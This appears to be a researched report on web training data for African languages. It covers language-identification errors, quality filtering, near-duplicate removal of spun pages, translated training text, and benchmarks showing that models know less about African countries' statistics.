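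Whether bots and machine translation help a community depends on whether enough speakers check the output. The edition in Nawat, a language spoken mainly in El Salvador, spent 16 years in the Incubator and was dormant for many of them. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) reports that a group revived it by organising speakers and giving them technical training, and that it became an official edition in January 2026.

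The Wikimedia Foundation is also working on a way to correct template articles in bulk. Its Abstract Wikipedia project would store each statement once in a language-independent form and use a small program for each language to turn it into a sentence. One statement could produce "Berlin is the capital of Germany" in English and "Berlin ist die Hauptstadt Deutschlands" in German. An editor who updated the area of Central Visayas would update it in every edition that used the statement, including Pangasinan. Because the project would also publish the same facts in many languages at once, a developer who removed highly parallel sentences, as Thompson and colleagues suggested, might delete the corrected articles along with the bad translations.

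## What corpus cleaning removes, and what training experiments show

The cleaning steps that developers already use discard most of the web and can delete good pages along with bad ones. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes an English pipeline that dropped about half of Common Crawl's documents because software did not label them English, and had dropped nearly 90% by the end. A Yoruba page therefore had almost no chance of entering that corpus, and it can enter a Yoruba corpus only if language-identification software labels it Yoruba.

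### Pages lost to wrong language labels

Common Crawl labels only 0.057% of its pages as being in an African language, according to *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), a post by Data Science for Social Impact, a research lab at the University of Pretoria. In a release of two billion items, that is about 1.1 million pages. The labels cover only 28 of more than 2,000 African languages, and pages in the others are counted as something else. The true share may therefore be higher, although pages wrongly labelled as African-language inflate the figure.

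The lab writes that much of Africa's "missing" data was online under the wrong label, such as a Hausa page labelled as Arabic or a Chichewa forum post labelled as English. It does not count these pages. Its evidence is *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026), a test of language identifiers that it helped to build. More than eighty volunteers marked the language of real web text, producing 373,230 lines in 109 languages and dialects, and the team tested eight identifiers on them.

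The table compares those results with scores on FLORES+, a set of professionally translated sentences. F1 scores run from 0 to 100 and penalise both false labels and missed ones. Each is averaged over the languages its identifier covers, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

| Identifier | Languages it can name | Clean text (FLORES+) | Web lines (CommonLID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 1,868 | 96.5 | 68.6 |
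| fastText, Meta's newer version | 218 | 92.2 | 72.6 |
| OpenLID | 193 | 90.4 | 68.0 |
| CLD2 | 158 | 87.8 | 79.3 |
| FUN-LangID | 1,634 | 86.2 | 57.8 |
| Franc | 414 | 80.4 | 61.3 |
| CLD3 | 99 | 71.5 | 66.2 |
| AfroLID, for African languages | 517 | 67.9 | 43.5 |

Every language identifier did worse on web text, but part of the drop may come from how the test handles labels. It lists Swahili under a broad code (4,031 lines) and a narrow one (12,383 lines). An identifier that gave all these lines the narrow code could have about a quarter of its Swahili labels marked wrong. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic matching of codes can miss such pairs.

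CommonLID also covers African languages unevenly. It has 16,455 lines of Hausa and 2,290 of Yoruba, but 168 of Igbo, 55 of Lingala, 4 of Zulu, and none of Somali, Wolof or Tswana. Volunteers could not search the raw web for pages in a given language, so the researchers used only documents that existing software had already assigned to one. If every identifier had labelled a Hausa page as Arabic, the page would probably never have reached a Hausa reader, so the test cannot measure how many pages wrong labels have hidden.

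On the African languages in a sample of 15,000 lines drawn from CommonLID and five other test sets, GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID, a dedicated language identifier, scored 90.6. The Pretoria lab also writes that the biggest general-purpose AI models score about 24 points below dedicated identifiers on CommonLID, but that gap comes from this mixed sample. The sample probably exaggerates GlotLID's lead, because the other test sets include Bible translations, which supplied most or all of GlotLID's training text in many small languages. In 76 widely supported languages, the gap was under two points.

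False labels do the most damage in small languages. GlotLID labelled a French line about Calvin Klein websites as Northern Sotho, and an Uzbek line about birthday messages as Hausa. Such mistakes are rare, and in the pooled tests GlotLID wrongly gave a language's label to an average of 0.006% of lines in other languages, across 1,351 languages. But at that rate, it would wrongly add 120,000 pages to a language's corpus in a release of two billion pages. If the language had 10,000 real pages in the release and GlotLID found them all, 92% of the resulting corpus would be in other languages.

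*FineWeb2* reports that contamination sometimes exceeds 90% in small languages that resemble a large one. For each language, the team listed words that are common in it and rare elsewhere, then counted the documents that contained none of them. In about a third of 1,900 languages, more than 10% of documents failed this test. The team removed the failures in those languages, except where the web address pointed to the right language. A hand check of three small languages found that the filtering raised the share of correctly labelled documents by almost 30% in some cases.

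### Whose pages the quality filters drop

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the C4 corpus in stages for *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, an early study of quality filtering. Google had made C4 from Common Crawl's April 2019 release and used it to train its T5 model. The release held 1.1 billion English documents. Rules about length, punctuation and language cut these to 395 million. Deleting every document that contained a word on a blocklist of "bad" words left 365 million.

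The blocklist removed 8% of the remaining documents but 21% of the text, probably because long documents are more likely to contain a listed word. In a sample of 100,000 deleted documents, only 31% belonged to groups of largely sexual documents. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. The list included "sex", so the filter could easily have removed a health ministry's page on preventing HIV in Malawi.

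Dodge and colleagues also found that the blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. They identified dialect with a classifier trained on American tweets. The classifier has no category for Nigerian or Kenyan English, so the result may not hold for African writers.

The same study looked up where 175,000 of C4's pages were hosted. The United States hosted 51.3% of them, and Nigeria hosted 0.03% as many, or about 27 pages. Many Nigerian sites rent space on foreign servers, so such figures are a poor measure of who wrote the corpus, though people often use them that way.

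*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million English-language websites with an "about" page and used software to find the places those pages named. It assigned 6.5 million sites to a country, with about 91% accuracy in a hand check. About 30,000 sites were Nigerian and 3 million American, a ratio of 1%. That is more than thirty times the ratio that hosting suggests, though *AboutMe* counted websites and the hosting study counted pages. Sub-Saharan and northern Africa together had about 224,000 sites, or 3.4% of those assigned to a country.

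Lucy and colleagues then scored one page from each site with ten filters that developers had used. Some quality filters give higher scores to pages that resemble Wikipedia, books or pages that Reddit users link to. Other filters identify English. For nine of the filters, they estimated how the score depends on region, topic, length and type of owner. The comparison below adds up these estimates, in standard deviations of each filter's score. A positive number means a higher score and a better chance of staying in the corpus.

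| Filter | American page compared with African page | Asian page compared with African page | Page twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles Wikipedia, web links and books | −0.06 | 0.00 | +0.14 |
| Resembles pages linked from Reddit | +0.03 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| Resembles pages that Wikipedia cites | −0.06 | −0.03 | +0.11 |
| Resembles Wikipedia (classifier) | −0.14 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Resembles Wikipedia (predictability) | +0.05 | −0.10 | +0.13 |
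| English, by fastText | +0.03 | −0.15 | +0.21 |
| English, by CLD2 | +0.05 | −0.16 | +0.02 |
| English, by CLD3 | +0.05 | −0.17 | +0.13 |
| English, by langdetect | +0.03 | −0.07 | +0.06 |

African and American pages of the same length, topic and type of owner get nearly the same score. The filters treat Asian pages worse, partly because many contain passages in other languages. The result for African pages is some evidence against the idea that quality filters single out English text from Africa. But the study began with pages that fastText had accepted as probably English, so it excluded any that failed that test, perhaps including many in Nigerian Pidgin.

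Length and topic usually matter more than region. On the Reddit-based filter, news scored 0.77 above art, and cleaning and repair services scored 0.39 below art. A 1,000-word article from a content farm would therefore tend to outscore a 125-word notice from a district office. Lucy and colleagues also found that English identifiers can make errors on names of people, products and places outside the English-speaking world. A list of village clinics would be full of such names.

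None of these scores measures whether the text is first-hand. Travel was the most common topic among sites associated with northern Africa, at 9%, and the researchers suspect that many of those sites are written for outsiders.

### Why reworded copies survive near-duplicate removal

Comparing every page with every other would take far too long, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. FineWeb2 applies it to sequences of five words:

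1. The software lists all the five-word sequences on a page.
2. A formula turns each sequence into a number that looks random but is always the same for that sequence. The software keeps the smallest number.
3. It repeats this with 112 different formulas, so each page ends up with 112 numbers.
4. It sorts the numbers into 14 groups of eight. If two pages match on all eight numbers in any group, it treats them as near-duplicates.

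Let s be the overlap between two pages, meaning the sequences they share divided by all the distinct sequences in either. The chance that they have the same smallest number under one formula is s. With r numbers in a group, the chance that a whole group matches is s^r, and the chance that it does not is 1 − s^r. With b groups, the chance that none matches is (1 − s^r)^b, so the chance of catching the pair is

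1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With b = 14 and r = 8, the software catches a pair with an overlap of 0.75 about 77% of the time, and a pair with an overlap of 0.5 about 5% of the time. Overlap is the number of sequences two pages share divided by the number of distinct sequences across both. If each page has 1,000 sequences and they share 750, the overlap is 750/1,250, or 0.6, and the software catches the pair only 21% of the time.

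Changing one word breaks up to five sequences. The table assumes that a spinner replaces words at random and keeps the length the same.

| Words replaced | Sequences left intact | Overlap | Chance of catching the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 90% | 0.82 | 97% |
| 1 in 20 | 77% | 0.63 | 30% |
| 1 in 10 | 59% | 0.42 | 1% |
| 1 in 4 | 24% | 0.13 | about 1.5 in a million |

The last row is the minimum rate recommended in the manual for The Best Spinner. Near-duplicate removal therefore catches reprinted wire copy and lightly edited versions of it, but almost always misses pages that someone has spun properly or rewritten with a language model.

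The software is more likely to catch mass-produced versions, because it also joins chains of matches. Suppose a farm publishes 1,000 versions of an article and any two overlap by half. Each version would match about 50 others by chance, so the versions would probably form one cluster, and the software would keep a single page. With one word in four replaced, a farm would need millions of versions before they formed one cluster.

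Deduplication was also incomplete in HPLT v2, the web corpus in which Dahir found that 17.3% of the Somali documents were exact copies. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies* that they removed near-duplicates only within each crawl. A Somali page that appeared in five crawls could therefore enter the corpus five times, which may explain many of the copies Dahir found.

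Burchell and colleagues also deleted pages whose code showed signs of machine translation. This catches some pages translated by plug-ins but misses translated text pasted into an ordinary page. A classifier they later ran on the finished corpus labelled 3.3% of the text as machine-translated. The classifier was trained on only 16 languages, so the figure is weak evidence about Hausa or Amharic text.

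When the *FineWeb2* team removed near-duplicates, it recorded how many each kept page had. Its quality filters rejected an unusually large share of pages with no copies and of pages with very many. The team therefore repeated pages with a moderate number of copies up to ten times in training, and test scores generally rose.

This method could be harmful for under-documented places. If several sites reprinted a dispatch about a flood in Mozambique, it could count ten times, while a local reporter's account published once would count once. None of the team's tests would detect the difference.

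### Whether cleaner text trains better models

By 2021, audits had shown that many crawled corpora were poor, but not how much this hurt the models trained on them. Artetxe, Aldabe and colleagues tested this for Basque in *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?* (2022). They built a corpus called EusCrawl from 33 chosen websites, mostly local news, and compared it with Wikipedia and the Basque parts of mC4 and of CC100, another corpus made from Common Crawl. Native speakers rated 100 documents each from EusCrawl, mC4 and CC100 without knowing the source, and judged 66% of the EusCrawl documents to be high quality, against less than 33% for each of the other two.

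The researchers then trained a RoBERTa-base model on each corpus and tested each model on five tasks, including sorting news by topic and finding names.

| Training corpus | Size in tokens | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| CC100 | 416 million | 67.9 |
| mC4 | 1,004 million | 67.2 |
| EusCrawl | 423 million | 66.5 |
| Wikipedia | 66 million | 58.9 |

The cleanest corpus did no better than the two noisy ones. Wikipedia did much worse, probably because it is small and covers a narrow range of writing. Some of the tests used tweets, which resemble a general crawl more than they resemble news, so the comparison partly measured subject matter and style. RoBERTa does not generate text, and Artetxe and colleagues warn that quality might matter more for models that do, which include nearly all current assistants.

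The researchers also found that much of the content of their 33 websites was missing from mC4 and CC100, although it was good Basque. Common Crawl had not collected all of it, and the filters had removed some of the rest.

The *FineWeb2* experiments used models that generate text. The team trained separate models for nine languages, including Swahili, each with 1.46 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). To test each cleaning step, it compared two models that differed only in whether their training text had gone through that step. The team trained 207 models, each on 29 billion tokens, just to choose filter settings.

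The quality filters raised test scores in all nine languages. Removing near-duplicates usually helped, but the gain varied a lot and did not depend on how much text a language had. With the full pipeline, FineWeb2 produced better models than earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages, although specialist corpora built for a single language sometimes did better.

In Swahili, the best results came from discarding almost 65% of the pages GlotLID had labelled as Swahili, starting with those it was least sure about. That suggests much of the labelled text was worthless for training. But AfriqueLLM counts only 1.05 billion tokens of Swahili in the finished corpus, so a run of 29 billion tokens would repeat the same text nearly 30 times. Cleaning may affect a Swahili model trained that way differently from one trained on fresh text throughout.

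These results conflict with the Basque study less than they seem to. FineWeb2's filters mostly remove gibberish, boilerplate and text in other languages, which helps nearly any model. The Basque study compared corpora that developers had already filtered, and the remaining differences in quality mattered little for simple tasks. Neither study tested whether removing spun text improves a model's knowledge of places.

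Cleaning also cannot add variety. After all the cleaning steps, 1,320 of FineWeb2's 1,868 combinations of language and script still drew more than half of their documents from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

### Training on machine-translated text

Some developers deliberately add machine translations because a small language has too little other text. Doshi, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2024), in *Do Not Worry if You Do Not Have Data*, translated English web pages into Hindi and Gujarati with IndicTrans2, a strong translation system for Indian languages. They then filtered the output with a very small language model trained only on clean text in the target language.

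The filter relied on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p)

Here N is the number of words and p is the probability the model gave each word, given the words before it. If the model gives every word a 1 in 50 chance, the perplexity is 50. Garbled translations tend to score higher than normal prose, so a model with 28 million parameters can help remove them with little compute.

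The researchers then trained new models on clean or translated text. The Hindi models had 85 million parameters and the Gujarati models had 28 million. The table gives their average scores on tests of understanding, such as sorting news and judging sentiment, and tests of writing, such as producing headlines and summaries.

| Training text | Hindi, understanding | Hindi, writing | Gujarati, understanding | Gujarati, writing |
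|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean web text | 77.6 | 32.0 | 80.0 | 15.5 |
| Translated, unfiltered | 74.3 | 31.1 | 77.7 | 14.4 |
| Translated, filtered | 76.6 | 31.1 | 79.6 | 15.3 |
| Translated and filtered, then 10% more training on clean text | 77.5 | – | 80.2 | – |

Filtering recovered most of the loss in understanding scores, and a little clean text at the end of training recovered nearly all the rest. The test was demanding because the translations replaced an equal amount of clean text. A developer with a small Hausa corpus would add translations to it instead, so the benefit could be larger than these scores suggest.

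The method needs a good translation program and enough clean text to train the filter. Both exist for Hindi and Gujarati, but many African languages have neither. *FineWeb2* notes that many tests in languages other than English are themselves machine translations, and such tests may not reveal unnatural language.

Doshi and colleagues found a larger loss when they translated Hindi pages into English. The average score on English tests fell from 76.9 to 71.8. The score on a test of whether a sentence is acceptable English fell from 40.3 to 31.1, and filtering raised it only to 34.0.

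*Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) extended that second experiment to 24 source languages, including Swahili, Zulu and Kinyarwanda. Google's Gemma 3 27B had translated parts of FineWeb2 into English. Kunz trained small models of 125 million parameters on 100 megabytes or one gigabyte of these translations, then measured their perplexity on ordinary English web pages. The grammar test gave each model pairs of sentences, one correct and one faulty, and counted how often the model assigned the correct one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%.

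| Source of the English text | Distinct words in 100 MB | Perplexity, 100 MB | Perplexity, 1 GB | Grammar, 100 MB | Grammar, 1 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written in English | 835,517 | 29.1 | 15.3 | 67.1% | 75.4% |
| Translated from Swedish | 509,665 | 38.2 | 21.0 | 67.7% | 74.4% |
| Translated from Swahili | 492,842 | 42.8 | 22.6 | 66.0% | 72.8% |
| Translated from Zulu | 526,206 | 40.9 | 25.7* | 67.0% | 70.5%* |
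| Translated from Kinyarwanda | 350,870 | 63.5 | 34.9* | 65.2% | 71.6%* |

*Less than one gigabyte was available.

No model trained on translations predicted English as well as the one trained on native text. The vocabulary shrank by more than a third for Swahili and by more than half for Kinyarwanda. With a gigabyte of text, grammar scores also fell, but only by a few points. The better Gemma translated a source language, the lower the perplexity of the resulting model (correlation about −0.8). Source languages whose grammar resembles English gave better grammar scores at the larger size.

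Kunz considers these results close to a best case, because translation into English is easier than translation into a small language. The Swahili row may also reflect damage from an earlier translation, since some of FineWeb2's Swahili pages were probably machine-translated from English. Gemma would have translated those back into English, producing round-trip translations like the ones spinners make.

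The two experiments mostly agree that translated text is worse training data than native text, but that the loss is modest when the translation is good. A small language may have no native text to use instead. Kunz accepts that including translated data can improve models for such languages and cites several studies that used it.

Translation also carries subject matter from one language to another. A Hindi model trained on translated American pages is trained on Hindi sentences about America. Translating into English has an advantage that test scores don't measure. In a sample of Kunz's corpora, the English translated from Telugu, a language of southern India, contained 45,654 mentions of people, compared with 24,694 in native English text of the same size. Translating good Hausa newspapers into English would similarly add text about northern Nigeria to the English corpus, though the style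 would be somewhat worse.

A related worry is model collapse, the loss of variety when each generation of models trains on text written by the previous one. Rare facts are most at risk. Suppose one sentence in a million mentions a village, and a developer trains the next model on a million sentences generated by the current one. Even if the current model mentions the village at exactly the right rate, there is a 37% chance that none of those sentences mentions it, in which case the next model cannot learn about it.

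That example assumes that generated text replaces the original. If the developer keeps the original sentences and adds the generated ones, the village stays in the data but makes up a smaller share. Web archives are closer to this second case because they accumulate old pages. Doshi and Kunz each tested a single round of translated text, so their results are limited evidence about repeated rounds.

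### Adding pages to the crawl

Developers can also look for text that crawlers have missed. A crawler may never reach a site that nobody links to unless the site's address is among its seeds, the addresses it starts from. For the AfirkaLLM project, the Pretoria lab had 85 contributors in 19 countries choose 700 seed addresses in 34 languages. According to Data Science for Social Impact, Common Crawl then collected 28.75 million pages from 15,561 domains for its late-2025 release, and the campaign added 343,000 pages in African languages. Setswana pages increased by 279% over the previous crawl, Sango pages by 259% and Luganda pages by 160%.

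Crawls vary between releases, so some of this growth might have happened anyway, but increases that large are unlikely to be due to chance. Only about 1.2% of the 28.75 million pages are in African languages. Many of the others are probably in English or French, and those from African sites may be first-hand text about African places.

The lab then shortlisted 892,000 pages that might be in African languages. It kept a page only if AfroLID and GlotLID both assigned it the same language, which left 109,062 pages, or 12%. The lab's post does not include a breakdown of the other 783,000. Many were probably in other languages, but the rule must have removed some good pages too. If each identifier correctly labelled 70% of the pages that really were in African languages, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on only 49%. Agreement also doesn't show who wrote a page, because both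 identifiers can correctly label a machine-translated article as Hausa.

The lab combined its crawl with existing collections, including FineWeb2, WURA, HPLT, MADLAD-400, GlotCC and Wikipedia. Of about 26.6 million documents, it removed roughly 9 million as too short and 1 million as exact duplicates. That left 16.5 million documents with 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages. The total probably still includes repeats, because several of these collections draw on Common Crawl, and exact matching misses a repeated page if two collections extracted its text slightly differently.

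Afrikaans and Swahili make up about half of the tokens, while 86 languages have fewer than 10,000 tokens each, about the length of a long magazine article. Better labels and more seeds can help those languages only if people have already put text in them online.

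## Tests of what models know about African countries

None of the training experiments on cleaned or translated text tested what models know about places. Other researchers have asked finished models the same questions about different countries and compared the scores. Models do worse on African countries than on rich ones in all of these tests, but the reasons are harder to establish.

### World Bank figures for about 200 countries

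Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models released in 2023 for 11 statistics that the World Bank publishes, such as population, unemployment and access to electricity. With about 200 countries per statistic, each model faced 2,225 questions. The researchers compared each answer, a, with the official figure, b:

error = |a − b| / max(a, b)

A perfect answer has an error of 0. If a country has 20 million people and the model answers 10 million or 40 million, the error is 0.5. The average error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa, about 1.5 times as high. In 15 of the 20 models, Sub-Saharan Africa had the highest error of the World Bank's seven regions.

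Some of that gap may come from the choice of statistics. Nearly everyone in a rich country has electricity, so a model can answer "100%" for Denmark without having learned anything about the country. The same guess has an error of 0.5 for a country where half the people have electricity. The formula also turns small misses into large errors when the true figure is small. An answer of 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person has an error of 0.5 if the true figure is 0.1, while an answer of 14 tonnes has an error of only 0.07 if the true figure is 15. Carbon emissions were among the statistics with the widest gaps, but gaps appeared for nearly every statistic, so these two effects are unlikely to explain all of them.

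Neither a country's population nor the size of its economy predicted models' error on it well. Moayeri and colleagues suspected a shortage of training data, but noted that many models had probably been trained on World Bank tables, which cover every country, and left the cause open. Some models cited the World Bank without being asked, but the average error in 650 such answers was 0.465, so the citation did not indicate accuracy.

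One model, from the company Cohere, was tested with and without web search. Search cut its average error from 0.416 to 0.231 and shrank the gap between the income groups with the most and least error from 0.15 to 0.02. Usable figures for poor countries were therefore online, but the model either had not learned them or could not recall them.

### The same questions in five languages

All of the *WorldBench* questions were in English, so they could not show how much worse models answer questions in other languages. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect separately from the errors models make because they never learned a fact.

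Native speakers at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin and translated them into English. Most are about official figures on population and health, such as the fertility rate. The researchers also asked equivalent questions about Britain and the United States in all five languages, for a total of 1,500 questions per model. They tested six large general-purpose models and two small ones adapted to African languages. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across all eight models.

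| Country asked about | In English | In Nigerian Pidgin | In Hausa | In Igbo | In Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.1 | 13.2 | 11.2 |
| Britain | 49.2 | 44.9 | 35.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 |
| United States | 50.2 | 44.2 | 35.1 | 33.5 | 26.6 |

In English, models scored about 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about the other two countries. On the Nigerian questions, they scored 9 points lower in Yoruba than in English. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the models' lack of knowledge about Nigeria lowers scores more than the change of language does.

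They also point out that switching to Yoruba cost much more, 22 to 24 points, on the British and American questions, where the models had more knowledge to lose. In proportion, though, the loss was about the same for all three countries. Scores in Yoruba were 53% to 56% of the scores in English, whichever country the question was about. In Hausa they were 70% to 75%, and in Pidgin 87% to 91%. The whole table therefore roughly fits a simple rule:

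score ≈ (English score for the country) × (share that survives in the language)

In relative terms, asking in Yoruba reduces correct answers about Nigeria by about 44%, and asking about Nigeria instead of Britain or the United States reduces correct answers by about 60%. The knowledge effect is still larger, but the gap is smaller than the drops of 30 and 9 points suggest.

GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, two of the strongest models, answered questions about Britain and the United States almost as well in Nigerian languages as in English, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 got about two-thirds fewer right in the Nigerian languages. The stronger models had less of an advantage on questions about Nigeria. In English, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 scored 66% to 79% on the British and American questions but 28% or 29% on the Nigerian ones. No model scored above 31% on Nigeria in any language. With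 100 questions, a score of 28% has a margin of error of about nine points, so the differences between those three models on Nigeria are too small to rank them.

The two adapted models did not make up for this. One of them, N-ATLaS, was trained on about 200,000 examples each in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, but it scored only 12% on the Nigerian questions in Hausa, 8% in Yoruba and 6% in Igbo. Training on text in a language evidently does not guarantee knowledge of the place where it is spoken. But the researchers did not test the original Llama 3 model that N-ATLaS started from, so the adaptation may have added some knowledge.

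### Whether the answers were missing or hard to express

Afolabi and colleagues tested whether models knew Nigerian facts but could not state them in Nigerian languages. They kept the questions in those languages but asked for the answers in English. Average scores rose by 1.9 points for Yoruba and 0.5 for Pidgin, and fell by 0.2 for Igbo and 0.9 for Hausa.

They infer that a model that fails on a Nigerian fact in Yoruba does not know the fact. This goes too far. The test shows that writing the answer is not the main obstacle, but the question was still in Yoruba, and the model could have misread it. Models also answered nearly twice as many Nigerian questions correctly in English as in Yoruba.

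The main conclusion holds despite this objection, because the models failed about 80 of every 100 Nigerian questions even in English. They failed about 89 in Yoruba. If the models can also answer in English every question they answer correctly in Yoruba, language accounts for about 9 of those 89 failures.

The answers to 81 of the 100 Nigerian questions come from one report on the 2024 Demographic and Health Survey, a large household survey, so a model's score depends largely on whether it learned that report. The full report appeared in 2025, after some models may have finished training, and a model that gave figures from the 2018 survey would usually be wrong. Afolabi and colleagues reject the survey's recency as an explanation for the low scores because the score on questions about the 2006 census was only slightly higher, at 9.2% against 8.6% for the 2024 survey, but only three questions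 concern that census.

The researchers also collected the British and American answers differently. An AI research assistant looked up the figures in official statistics, and the Nigerian question writers then checked them. This may have favoured figures that are easy to find online, which models are also more likely to have learned.

Claude Opus 5 marked every answer, including its own, and no human marked them independently. Most answers are single numbers, which limits how much a biased judge could affect the marks.

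### Fifty-four countries and three subjects

To see whether Nigeria was typical, the researchers wrote 6,689 questions in English about all 54 African countries and put them to Claude Opus 5, which answered 97.7% of the politics questions correctly, 95.8% of the culture questions and 26.0% of the statistics questions. The politics and culture questions cover prominent facts such as capitals, leaders and landmarks.

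Overall scores ranged from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco, with Nigeria at 36.0%. These totals understate how much the model's statistical knowledge differs between countries, because about 25 of the questions on each country are easy ones about culture and politics. If the model got nearly all of those right, it answered roughly one in ten statistical questions correctly for Chad and half for Morocco.

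A country's score depends only weakly on how much Wikipedia has about it. In 2013 Egypt and South Africa each had more than ten times as many place articles as Sierra Leone, Rwanda or Lesotho. Egypt scored 47.2% and South Africa 46.8%, compared with 45.6% for Sierra Leone, 41.6% for Rwanda and 39.2% for Lesotho.

Afolabi and colleagues make a similar argument by comparing Britain and the United States. The models scored about the same on both, although the United States has far more text online, so the researchers conclude that online prominence cannot explain Nigeria's low score. But Britain is also very well documented, and extra text may make much more difference for a less documented country like Nigeria.

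Claude Opus 5 is the only model with scores for the 54 countries, and nobody has asked it the same questions about rich countries. Harder questions on prominent subjects might also expose gaps. *ListQA* (2026), a test of list-form facts from Wikipedia, reports that models did worst on African and Asian content and better on the Americas and Europe. North America supplies 78% of its questions, so the African results come from a much smaller sample.

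### Why a test of culture points to language

Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Afri-MCQA* that language is the main problem, the opposite of the conclusion in *NaijaFacts*. They hired native speakers living in 12 African countries to write about 7,500 questions about pictures of everyday culture, in English and 15 African languages. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. The table also includes a separate English general-knowledge test they used for comparison.

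| Model | General knowledge, in English | African culture, in English | African culture, in African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.0% | 78.7% | 76.3% |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 62.2% | 55.2% | 41.5% |
| Gemma 3n 2B | 53.6% | 51.5% | 40.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-Omni 7B | 73.8% | 49.8% | 31.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-Omni 3B | 65.8% | 50.7% | 31.0% |

When the language changed from English to an African one, scores fell by 13 to 47 points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and by 2 to 20 points on the cultural questions. Tonja and colleagues treat the larger drop as a gap in language understanding and the smaller one as a gap in cultural knowledge, and conclude that language matters more.

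However, both drops come from changing the language, so both are language effects. Measuring the knowledge effect would have required similar English questions about the culture of, say, Italy. The general knowledge test is the nearest substitute, and every model did better on it than on African culture, but that test had no pictures and may have been easier.

Afolabi and colleagues explain the clash by subject matter. The web has plenty of text about everyday culture, so models answer more of those questions correctly in English, and their scores can fall further in another language. The web covers official statistics so poorly that models usually get those questions wrong even in English. The paper's table supports this explanation. If a model keeps 56% of its English score in Yoruba, a score of 20% falls by 9 points and a score of 80% falls by 35.

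The explanation does not mean models understand African culture well. Gemini's score in English fell to 38% when Tonja's team removed the four options and had it write its own answer. The "culture" questions in *NaijaFacts* are also a different kind of test, because knowing a national landmark is easier than interpreting a photograph of a local custom.

The two studies also tested different models. Most of the models in *Afri-MCQA* are small and weak in African languages. Gemini, the strongest, scored only 2.4 points lower in African languages than in English, but it got 21% of the English questions wrong. For Gemini, the *Afri-MCQA* results also suggest that language is the smaller problem.

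Models can appear to know more about a country when asked in a local language. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models on which country a person, city or festival belongs to, in 13 languages including Swahili. Llama 3 70B made errors on 2.4% of questions when the language matched the country, and on 9.9% otherwise. But every answer was a country, so the language of the question gave a hint. A model that tended to answer "Kenya" to any question in Swahili would do well on Swahili questions about Kenya without knowing anything about the people or places in them.

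### Difficulty with numbers, in a well-documented country

Models may do badly on Nigerian statistics because they know little about Nigeria, or because they do badly on statistics about any place. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) offers a useful comparison because it tests models on 526 counties in the United States. Its 14,782 questions come from the census and related official data, local news, and local discussion groups on Reddit.

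The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, scored 56.8% on questions about news and discussions. No model scored above 15.5% on census figures, where answers within 2% of the true figure counted as correct. So models usually get numbers about small places wrong, even in a country with abundant text online.

Models also have trouble with figures for large economies. In *StatGPT*, a paper from the International Monetary Fund, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) warn that chatbots often return plausible but incorrect official figures. According to Conversable Economist's *StatGPT* (2026), the team asked for growth rates for the G7, seven large rich economies, and repeated the request ten times.

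In *NaijaFacts*, however, the three strongest models correctly answered most of the questions about national statistics for Britain and the United States, most likely because those statistics are repeated so often. Thousands of news stories may quote the American birth rate, but few writers ever quote the share of fertilised cropland in one Kansas county. Chad's national statistics may be closer to the county's than to America's in how often they are quoted.

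The two tests cannot show precisely how much of the Nigerian gap is geographic, because they used different models, questions and marking rules, and *LocalBench* compared census questions with news questions that OpenAI's o3 had written from articles and posts. They do show that models score low on African statistics partly because they have trouble with rarely repeated numbers in general. Only the gap between countries on matched questions needs a geographic explanation.

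In *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?*, a follow-up with over 12,000 questions, Gao and Thebault-Spieker (2026) found that models did worse on rural areas than on cities when the questions came from local news, but worse on cities when they came from social media. They attribute the social media result to slang and complicated conversations.

### Whether spun text is to blame

Afolabi and colleagues think Nigerian statistics are hard for models because the figures sit in tables inside PDF reports, while training corpora consist mostly of running prose. They do not blame spun text. They recommend letting a model look up the official table when someone asks. The World Bank's *Data360 MCP* already does something similar by letting AI agents fetch series directly from the bank's data. Cohere's improvement with search also suggests that looking up the figures would help.

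The PDF explanation is plausible for the 2024 survey, but nobody has tested it, and it does not fit all the evidence. The statistics for the 54 countries come from World Bank and survey databases that software can read directly. All the *WorldBench* figures come from one source with the same format for every country, and models still made larger errors on African countries. Format alone cannot explain that difference, which might come from how often other writers repeat each country's figures.

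The high scores on politics and culture are evidence against the strong claim that spun text has seriously corrupted what models learn about Africa. If it had, Claude Opus 5 should have made many mistakes about capitals and leaders, but it made few. Although spun pages may get such facts wrong, correct pages about them are plentiful, as they were for Kenya when Google showed its false snippet.

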